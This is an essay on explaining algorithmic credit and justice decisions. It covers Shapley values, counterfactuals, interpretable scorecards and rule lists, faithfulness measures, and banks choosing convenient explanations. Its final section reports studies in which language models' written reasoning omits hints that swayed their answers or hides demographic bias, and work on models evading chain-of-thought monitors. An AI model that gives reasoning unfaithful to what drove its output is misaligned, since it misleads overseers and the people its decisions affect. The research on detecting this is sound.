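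Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three of these desirable properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls if a change to the model increases that input's effect. But they assumed a fixed reference, and the choice of reference can determine the result, as the choice of comparison group did under Regulation B. Suppose the lender uses the original formula and compares the applicant with recent graduates it approved. On average, they earn €32,000, have a debt ratio of 0.2 and have spent 1.5 years in the job, which gives a score of 6.9.

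| Input | Her value | Average applicant | Contribution | Approved graduates | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 3 | 4 | −2 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Years in the job | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total score | 4 | 8.5 | −4.5 | 6.9 | −2.9 |

The two explanations list the reasons for the applicant's score in opposite orders because they compare her with different groups. One explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other why she scored lower than successful people at a similar stage of their careers. The model is fully known and both sets of contributions are exact, so more computing power or a better attribution method would not settle which explanation she should receive.

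Three inputs have 8 possible combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the model's output over everyone who shares the inputs already filled in, rather than using a single reference person. A common simplification treats the inputs as independent, which can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a person with one year of work experience and the salary of someone close to retirement.

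### Turning contributions into stated reasons

The lender still has to put the numbers into words for the refusal letter. It can rank the inputs that lowered the score, keep the top few and replace each with a standard phrase. If it gives two reasons and uses the average applicant as the reference, it will tell her that her income was too low and her employment too short. If it uses the approved graduates instead, it will cite her debts and her short employment. The lender has to choose which inputs to state when there are three hundred, though it could easily state all of them if there were only three.

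The lender also has to decide which inputs to group under the same phrase. If her salary and other income were separate inputs, each might contribute −1 in the comparison with the average applicant. Her time in the job, at −1.5, would then become the main reason given in the letter, even though nobody's score had changed.

These choices let a lender avoid giving embarrassing reasons without stating anything false. An auditor would need the reference and the grouping as well as the model to reproduce the letter.

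### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation, the form that the CJEU thought might be enough for CK, shows a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, without giving each input's contribution. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a borrower who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. They wanted an explanation that people could use without understanding the model and that companies could provide without revealing it.

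To find such a change, a program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's record. It looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is her real record, y′ is the output she wanted, and d is the distance between the real and altered records. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result is a record that would have got the loan and otherwise stays as near as possible to hers.

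Three changes would each bring the refused applicant to 5: €5,000 more income, a debt ratio of 0.4 or another year in the job. All three are equally valid as statements about the model. To pick the nearest, the lender has to put euros, ratios and years on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. This deviation is the median distance between people's values and the middle value.

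Suppose the deviations are €10,000 for income, 0.2 for debt and 2.5 years for time in the job. The distances are then 0.5 for the extra income, 1 for the lower debt and 0.4 for the extra year, so the letter would mention the extra year. If incomes in the pool varied twice as much, the distance for income would fall to 0.25, and the letter would mention income instead, even though nothing about the applicant had changed.

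Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each student, they looked for a change that would produce an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance gave absurd results because earlier grades have a much narrower range than exam scores. One student's grade-point average would have had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. When the distance was scaled to account for the difference in range, earlier grades stayed the same and the exam score changed.

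For the black students, the altered record also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

All of these are changes to the model's inputs, but a change in the applicant's life can affect several inputs at once. Suppose she takes a new job that pays €5,000 more. The extra income adds a point to her score, but her years in the job go back to zero, which takes the point away. With the same debt and a higher income, her debt ratio falls to about 0.51. Her new score is about 4.4, and the lender refuses her again. If she gets a raise in her present job instead, about €3,500 is enough, because the raise also lowers her debt ratio. The counterfactual described the model correctly, but it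 was a poor guide to changing jobs and overstated the raise she needed.

Wachter and colleagues chose to treat the inputs as independent. They argue that a causal model of how a person's circumstances affect each other would be hard to build and hard to explain to the public. They also point out that independence suits someone checking her record for errors, which is persuasive because a typing mistake changes one input without changing the others. The assumption is much less suitable for someone planning her next application.

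Even a realistic change may be the wrong one for the applicant. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that the most useful counterfactual is the one the applicant can most easily achieve, and the lender does not know whether she would find it easier to save money or to earn more. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. For the refused loan, this is clearly better than choosing one, because three short sentences would cover every change that would be enough on its own.

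### Models that people can read

An interpretable model can be read directly, so explaining its decisions doesn't require an approximation. Scorecards are among the oldest examples. Rudin mentions one from 1928 that predicted whether prisoners would violate parole and added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Its readability did not make it fair, but anyone who saw the card could object to those items.

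A modern scorecard can look just as simple even though an algorithm chose the items and the points. Rudin presents one that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items, each worth one point or minus one point, based only on age and previous arrests. A 22-year-old with two previous arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and the card converts this score of 2 into a risk of 73.1%. The algorithm builds the card by searching for a combination of whole-number weights that predicts well and uses few items. This is a much harder computation than fitting ordinary weights and rounding them, but rounding tends to give less accurate cards.

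A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed an algorithm called CORELS that finds the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to improve accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point to be included. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result that any extension of a partial list could achieve. If this is worse than a list it has already found, it discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. When it finishes, it has proved that no list made from the available rules does better on the training data, though another list might do better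 on new cases.

The loan formula is a very simple additive model, in which every extra year in the job is worth one point. A generalised additive model is more flexible because it replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so the first two years might count for a lot and the tenth for almost nothing. Anyone can plot the curves and read off what each input contributed. *FlagGAM* (2026) traces the idea to statistical work from 1987. A popular modern version, the explainable boosting machine, learns the curves from large numbers of small decision trees. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs, such as a penalty for having both high debt and a new job. Amsterdam chose this type of model for its experiment with screening welfare applications.

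Even when a model is interpretable, the lender must still choose which reasons to give. The loan formula is completely readable, yet changing the reference person reversed the order of the reasons. Rudin partly solves this problem for lending with a model made of alternative grounds for refusal. It might refuse anyone with at least four bad past accounts, or anyone with a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments. The lender can show an applicant one ground that applies to her, which is a complete reason for the refusal even if the model contains hundreds of others, and no reference person is needed. But if two grounds apply, she could fix the one she knows about and be refused again.

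### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to understand or whose owners keep them secret. Her central argument is that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in a tenth of them, nobody knows whether it is wrong for a given applicant. Experiments are needed to measure how wrong such explanations are in practice.

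Rudin's practical arguments draw on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. The calculation uses more than 130 factors, many of them from a survey. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of surveys with three entries. Rudin adds that the score doesn't include how serious the current crime was, so judges have to consider that separately. A judge who doesn't know this could easily assume that the score already covers it.

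Angelino and colleagues compared COMPAS with a rule list that CORELS had learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years in three situations:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the person has more than three previous offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On test data it was right for 66.5% of people, and COMPAS was right for 66.0%. A judge can apply the list from memory, and a defendant can see at once whether the court has his age or record wrong.

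Both COMPAS and the rule lists are wrong about a third of the time, so the comparison may show only that COMPAS is not very good. Rudin also reports that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison mainly shows that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate. Angelino and colleagues provide stronger evidence about complexity, because their rule lists were also as accurate as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees.

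Rudin gives a general reason why accurate interpretable models often exist. Data are limited and noisy, so many models often fit them about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can understand, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular problem.

Rudin also thinks the market discourages people from looking for interpretable models. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but nobody will pay much for three rules that fit on a card. Interpretable models also take more computing and expert time to build. Rudin considers this extra work small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about somebody's freedom, but the seller would pay for the work and somebody else would suffer the harm.

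### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin calls the idea that models must trade accuracy for interpretability a myth. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent clear quantities or categories, such as income or age. Most credit and welfare decisions use such data. Much of her evidence came from her own projects, including her team's entry in a 2018 competition where teams had to predict credit defaults with a black box and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on those data.

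*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This supports starting with a simple model, but the lost predictive power might matter a great deal to a lender with a million customers.

A recent health study supports Rudin almost completely. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used ten types of model to identify which of 442,067 Americans in a survey had had a heart attack. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random person who had had one above a random person who had not. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best black box 0.844. Even logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the loan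 formula, scored 0.8405. Removing two inputs that normally apply only to people who have already had a heart problem, such as an earlier diagnosis of coronary disease, lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between logistic regression and the best black box.

Broader comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 carefully selected tables and ranked the models by Elo, the chess rating system. Ratings are set so that a random forest with default settings, which is a black box, scores 1000. The explainable boosting machine scored well above that, at 1292, but LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1532. That 240-point lead means LightGBM would beat the explainable boosting machine in about four comparisons out of five.

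The leaders are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables. They can make predictions about a new table without further training. In October 2026, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) listed Kumo-Tabular at 1957 and TabPFN-3.5 at 1859. The leaders' advantage has very probably grown since the original list, although the ratings are not strictly comparable because the new list contains many more models.

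Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. TabArena also uses a measure that *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the tables. In the developer's results in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the newer model has a rating of 1866, and matching the best method on every table would reduce its error by 7%. Its predecessor has a rating of 1631, and the same reduction would be 11%. The 235-point lead, almost the same as LightGBM's lead over the additive model, therefore corresponded to a difference of only four percentage points. A model can win four times in five by small margins, though the relationship between rating and error may be different for lower-ranked models.

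These results fit together fairly well if the accuracy lost by using a simple model depends on how much information the table contains. Age and previous arrests are only of limited use in predicting whether somebody will be arrested again, and a simple model can probably extract most of the information they contain. A complex model has more to find in a table with many precise measurements that affect each other. The amount of data may also matter. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, and deep networks as generally the best choice when data are plentiful.

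The type of interpretable model matters too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most decisions about people, no method was consistently best. An organisation that buys a black box after finding one scorecard inaccurate has not shown that it needed the black box, because another interpretable model might have been accurate enough.

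The most accurate interpretable models may not really be interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces explainable boosting machines learn for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Models using his simpler shapes were about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets and came close to models with unrestricted pairs. Comparisons that count every additive model as readable may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. Other researchers are trying to reduce that loss by designing neural networks to be interpretable. One such network, *XNNTab* (2025), matched the standard black boxes on two datasets and was slightly behind the best of them on another.

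On tabular data, the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model instead of a black box ranges from unmeasurable to modest, and nobody can tell in advance how much it will be. This is a good argument for Rudin's proposal that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid the black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. That would need a rule on how close counts as equal, and a lender and its applicants might reasonably disagree about whether a difference of half a percentage point is close enough.

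Images and text are harder. A scorecard of pixels would be useless because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. This is encouraging, but classifying birds is very different from interpreting a medical file.

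Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that language models have removed Rudin's option of choosing an interpretable model in many areas, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes dividing the work between a language model and a separate network of explicit probabilities that experts specify in advance. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and the network would work out whether the person was eligible. The claimant could then challenge a particular step. Leonelli has not measured how well this would work, and he regards the translation from text into fixed categories as unsolved. A lender could similarly have a language model read payslips and the loan formula make the decision. The formula would be as readable as before, but it would not show whether the language model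 had read the payslips correctly.

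## Whether an explanation is true of the model

When a model makes the decision, European and American law require the explanation to match what the model did. Researchers call this match faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation seems to its reader. A refused applicant can judge only plausibility, because she sees the letter but not the model.

### Defining and measuring faithfulness

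Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a definition of a faithful explanation that an inspector can test. They treat the explanation as a second predictor, simple enough for people to read. For a record x, the model produces an output ŷ and the explanation predicts an output ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ = ŷ for x and for every small change to x. An inspector can measure how often the two outputs match and list the cases where they don't. A regulator could require faithful explanations for a certain share of decisions, which would let a lender use more complicated logic for the few cases that need it.

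The definition does not specify what counts as a small change or a match. Suppose again that the lender deducts 2 points from anyone who has both a debt ratio above 0.5 and less than two years in the job, so the applicant scores 2 points when she needs 5. A LIME explanation fitted closely around her record gives debt a weight of −5.

| Debt ratio | Model's score | Score the explanation predicts |
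|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (hers) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 |

At a ratio of 0.55, the explanation predicts both the score and the decision correctly. At 0.5 it gets the score wrong but the decision right, because scores of 4.5 and 2.5 both lead to refusal. At 0.4 it still predicts a refusal, but the lender would approve the loan. An inspector who tested only tiny changes in the ratio would find none of these errors and would judge the explanation perfectly faithful to the model.

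Researchers have since developed many other measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine how three common ones relate to each other. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the inputs:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of weights, I is a change to the inputs and s is the model's score. For the explanation above, infidelity is 0 if the inspector only lowers the debt ratio by 0.05. If she lowers it by 0.2, the weights predict a change of 1 point but the score changes by 3, so infidelity is 4.

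The other two measures suit explanations that only name the important inputs. Sufficiency is how much the output changes when the model has only the named inputs, so a small change is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the model has every input except the named ones, so a large change is good. Researchers developed both measures for text, where they can delete words. A lender would instead have to replace an applicant's values with somebody else's.

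Suppose the refusal letter may give only one reason, and the substitute values are those of the average applicant in the earlier example, who earns €40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.4 and has been in the job for 2.5 years.

| Reason in the letter | Score if only this input is hers | Score if only this input is average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.5 | 4 |
| Debt | 7.5 | 5 |
| Time in the job | 7 | 5.5 |

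Her real score is 2. Income is the best reason by sufficiency, because on its own it brings the score closest to 2, but the worst by comprehensiveness, because replacing it changes the score least. The measures conflict because the penalty applies only when she has both high debt and a new job, so neither triggers it alone, but removing either one lifts it.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, not that the measures are defective. Somebody still has to decide what the explanation asserts, which altered records should test it and how to combine the results. When they studied an American bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its refusal notices, they found that the legal setting justified some of these choices and left others open. Comprehensiveness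 is probably closer to what an applicant needs if she wants to know what to change, but "principal reasons" in Regulation B could mean either.

A faithful explanation can also mislead people about the world outside the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose some applicants' recorded income includes a housing allowance that has nothing to do with whether they repay. A good model would use the allowance to correct the income figure by subtracting it, so a faithful attribution would include the allowance. An applicant who saw the allowance listed in her letter would easily conclude that the lender thinks people with allowances are bad borrowers.

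### Disagreement between methods

Without access to a true explanation, a lender might run several methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

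Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables. One had seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the other had 20 inputs for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for at least several people. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers either ran each method until adding samples made little difference or used far more samples than recommended.

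The methods agreed more when the researchers checked only whether two top-five lists had the same members, but with seven inputs any two such lists must share at least three. On images, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and SHAP, which both scored large regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

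About 25 people who work with these methods also looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

The pattern also appears in newer credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs. But LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP, so a lender that used SHAP might never mention it in a refusal letter.

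LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. LIME estimates how the output changes near the applicant's record, while SHAP compares her with other people. Agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, which means a developer can adjust how much they agree.

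### The same method, run again

SHAP can also give different reasons for the same decision each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports running it five times for each person while keeping the model, the record and the prediction fixed. Each run drew a new random sample of 100 reference people, a size widely used in SHAP's official tutorials. For one German applicant whom the model confidently rejected, the top three inputs in one run were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, they were her savings, checking account and credit history.

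To separate serious disagreement from minor reordering, the researchers scrambled rankings by known amounts and used the lowest level of disagreement this produced as a threshold. They trained a neural network on data about 45,000 borrowers, with ten inputs each, and compared runs two at a time. The top-three lists differed by more than the threshold in 49% of comparisons, and the leading input was different in 43%. The contributions themselves hardly changed, and the distance between whole sets of them exceeded the corresponding threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding. Several inputs had contributions of similar size, so a tiny change was enough to reorder them. A lender that names only the top few inputs in its letter therefore reports the unstable ranking without the stable contributions behind it.

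The leading input was much more stable on two small datasets, where it kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs. On the borrower data, a better way of drawing the reference people reduced the 43% to 32%. Replacing the reference people with a few typical profiles made the runs nearly identical, but in 78 to 90% of comparisons the top three then differed by more than the threshold from the result with all the training data. A lender that reruns its software and gets the same reasons therefore can't conclude from that alone that the reasons are right.

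Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary between runs. The extra computing time is a weak reason not to do this in high-stakes cases. One run for 9,000 people took them about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds a person, so five runs would take less than a minute for each refused applicant.

Retraining the model is a harder problem. *Signal or noise?* compared attributions for neural networks that read heart traces and differed only in the random numbers that started their training. All the networks performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of just 0.52. All these attributions could be faithful if the networks compute their answers differently. In credit, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest predictors of default kept stable rankings across models, while the rankings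 of other inputs varied a lot.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* suggests caution about citing a high-ranking but unstable input in an adverse action notice. This is sensible statistical advice, but a lender could break the law by following it. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually considered in the decision. If the lender's model relied heavily on an input, the applicant is entitled to be told, even if an equally good model would have ignored that input.

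### Two theoretical limits

More computing power can reduce sampling noise. Two mathematical results apply even to explanations that somebody has computed exactly.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can tell people how a model behaves, for instance whether slightly less debt would raise the applicant's score. They make three assumptions:

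- The method is complete, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and a reference output.
- The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs.
- The model comes from a moderately rich class. Roughly, its behaviour near one person does not determine its behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP meets the conditions on the method, and neural networks easily meet the condition on the model. Under these conditions, a person who uses the attribution to infer the model's behaviour does no better than random guessing in some cases.

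The loan example can illustrate the problem if two lenders score debt with a curve instead of a fixed weight. At Northern Bank, the score falls steadily by 1 point as the debt ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At Southern Bank, it falls by 2 points between 0.4 and 0.5 and then rises by 1 point between 0.5 and 0.6, perhaps because the model learned a quirk in old data. The refused applicant has a ratio of 0.6 and the average applicant has a ratio of 0.4, so relative to the average, debt contributes exactly −1 to her score at both banks. But if she pays off a little debt, her score will go up at Northern and down at Southern.

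The theorem therefore rules out treating a SHAP contribution as advice, or as evidence of what a small change would do, when nothing else is known about the model. It doesn't show that SHAP fails on every model. The problem doesn't arise with the original loan formula, for example, because each weight has the same sign everywhere. The theorem also applies only to methods that are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to define the question first and then query the model repeatedly. Anyone who can run Southern Bank's model can find the quirk by testing a debt ratio of 0.55.

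Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cover more kinds of explanation and set a lower bar. They begin with what the recipient already knows about the model, expressed as a set F of functions that it might be, such as all decision trees. Once she hears the decision, she can discard every function that would have given her a different output, which leaves F_predict. Once she hears the explanation, she can also discard those that would have come with a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample S of other cases,

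P( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

To pass this test, an explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions on those cases that was possible given the decision alone. Ruling out a pattern in a tiny region around her own record would be enough. Repeating the decision as its own explanation would be perfectly faithful, but it would fail the test because it rules out nothing further.

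| Explanation | Uninformative if the model might be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
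| Counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest | None of these | The model belongs to any of these classes |

The proofs use the flexibility of complex models. A tree without a depth limit can have any number of tiny branches. For any SHAP explanation, any finite list of other people, and any predictions for those people, there is a tree that gives the applicant that explanation and the others those predictions. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

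Even an additive model can fail the test. If its curves can be arbitrarily jagged, SHAP is uninformative, although it calculates exactly what each curve contributed to the applicant's score. People can understand such a model by looking at the whole curves, but a list of contributions for one person shows only a single point on each.

Günther and colleagues count only conclusions that the recipient can draw with certainty. Real lenders don't use arbitrarily jagged models, and an applicant might be content with a conclusion that is probably right, but the paper leaves that version of the question to later research. The result also concerns what an explanation reveals about other records. An applicant who argues that she would have got the loan without some improper factor is making a claim about a record that differs from her own. This weakens the objection a lender could raise that the law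 only requires an explanation to describe what happened to the applicant's own record.

A lender could still add information about the model, such as a guarantee that it has a limited depth or that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. The second guarantee would make the form of explanation suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment considerably more useful, because the applicant would know that everyone closer to her than the counterfactual would also have been refused. Commonly used search programs do not provide this guarantee. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient, and their results apply to honest and dishonest lenders alike.

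### When the explainer is the party being questioned

A developer looking for a bug wants the true explanation, but a bank that has refused an applicant may prefer one that she can't use against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build their argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They note that people learn to trust explanations by checking them over a long relationship, which gives the explainer a reason to be truthful. A refused applicant, however, may deal with the bank only once.

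The bank also has a great deal of freedom. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the explanation:

- The method. They applied four to the same person and the same model, and the leading input changed with the method.
- The method's parameters, such as how wide an area LIME considers or how a counterfactual search measures distance.
- The model. On one dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.
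- The reference data. In a simple example with two groups of people, changing the reference group moved almost all the importance from one input to the other.

Counterfactuals allow just as much choice of explanation. With a common type of black-box model, each person in the German credit data had more than 100 counterfactuals. When the researchers switched to another model that made the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals still changed the decision.

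Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, but the argument doesn't depend on deception. Every choice on the list has respectable defenders, and no fact about the model makes any one of them correct. The bank can therefore pick the combination that suits it, and an applicant, a judge or a regulator will struggle to show that it chose wrongly.

One reply is to fix the method by law. A regulator could prescribe SHAP, a particular reference group and enough computation to make the results stable. The reference group would be a convention, but the law often relies on conventions. Accounting rules make it harder for managers to choose a flattering figure, even though they don't reveal the one true value of a company. With a fixed method, "how many points did debt take off her score, compared with the average approved applicant?" has a definite answer that an auditor can check. Regulation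 B's commentary already partly fixes the method, but it accepts two comparison groups that can produce different reasons.

Fixing the explanation method would not control the choice of model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that one accurate model was less appropriate than another. This worry seems smaller than the others, because a bank has to explain thousands of refusals by the same model and can't choose a new one to suit each applicant. It could still favour a model whose explanations rarely mention something embarrassing, such as where people live. A weaker rule, which let the bank choose its explanation method but made it register the choice in advance and use it for everyone, would still prevent most selection in individual cases.

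The other main reply is to have someone independent compute the explanation. This takes the choice away from the bank, but Bordt and colleagues object that it makes the explanation redundant. Checking an explanation requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that should test the model's decisions directly. Checking the bank's own explanations would mostly show whether they were consistent with its decisions, a consistency that Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call a weak kind of "sincerity".

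The objection is right about discrimination. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) retrained a model with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The model predicts which human rights an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights will say a state has violated. Differences between demographic groups did not shrink, but SHAP explanations became less faithful, as measured by sufficiency, in all five training runs. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have noticed a change but could not have told whether the model had become fairer.

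The objection is less convincing for a single refusal. An examiner investigating why the bank refused an applicant would change the applicant's debt or time in the job, rerun the model and compare the results. This is very close to computing a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and they care mainly that the examiner designs them. So their objection is to letting the bank choose the question, and the bank could still be required to answer a question set by someone else.

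This also favours explanations specific enough to be disproved. "Debt was an important factor" is hard to disprove, but a regulator can check "You would have got this loan with a debt ratio of 0.4" in seconds by altering the record and seeing whether the model still refuses it. A cryptographic proof could eventually show that the bank ran the prescribed calculation on the model it actually uses, without revealing the model. Where society is unwilling to give a deployer any discretion, Bordt and colleagues think the only solution is to forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models, although they knew of no research on how well those models work when the parties' interests conflict.

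### Language models that state their own reasons

A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can write its own explanation. Many now produce a passage of reasoning before they answer, and a bank could copy it into its decision letter. The model generates this passage in the same way as any other text, even though it may read like a record of how the model decided. Leonelli argues that an explanation produced after the fact has no formal relationship to the process behind the output, so a person who challenges the explanation is not challenging the decision itself.

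Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how often such reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

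In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview. When the instructions included realistic details about the company and its selectivity, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women. The models could also infer a candidate's background from clues such as the college attended. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so a rejected candidate could not have detected it by reading that reasoning.

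A model's stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hidden behaviour from earlier experiments harder, so that the models had to work through it in writing, and the behaviour became visible. This helps people who monitor models for complicated misconduct, but it helps a loan applicant less, because a model can mark her down for her address without writing out any steps. Emmons and colleagues name auditing for bias as a use where after-the-fact rationalisation is a serious problem.

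Looking inside a model sometimes explains its output more accurately than the model's own description does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers tested their account by altering internal features and checking whether the output changed as expected, which nobody can do with the model's own description.

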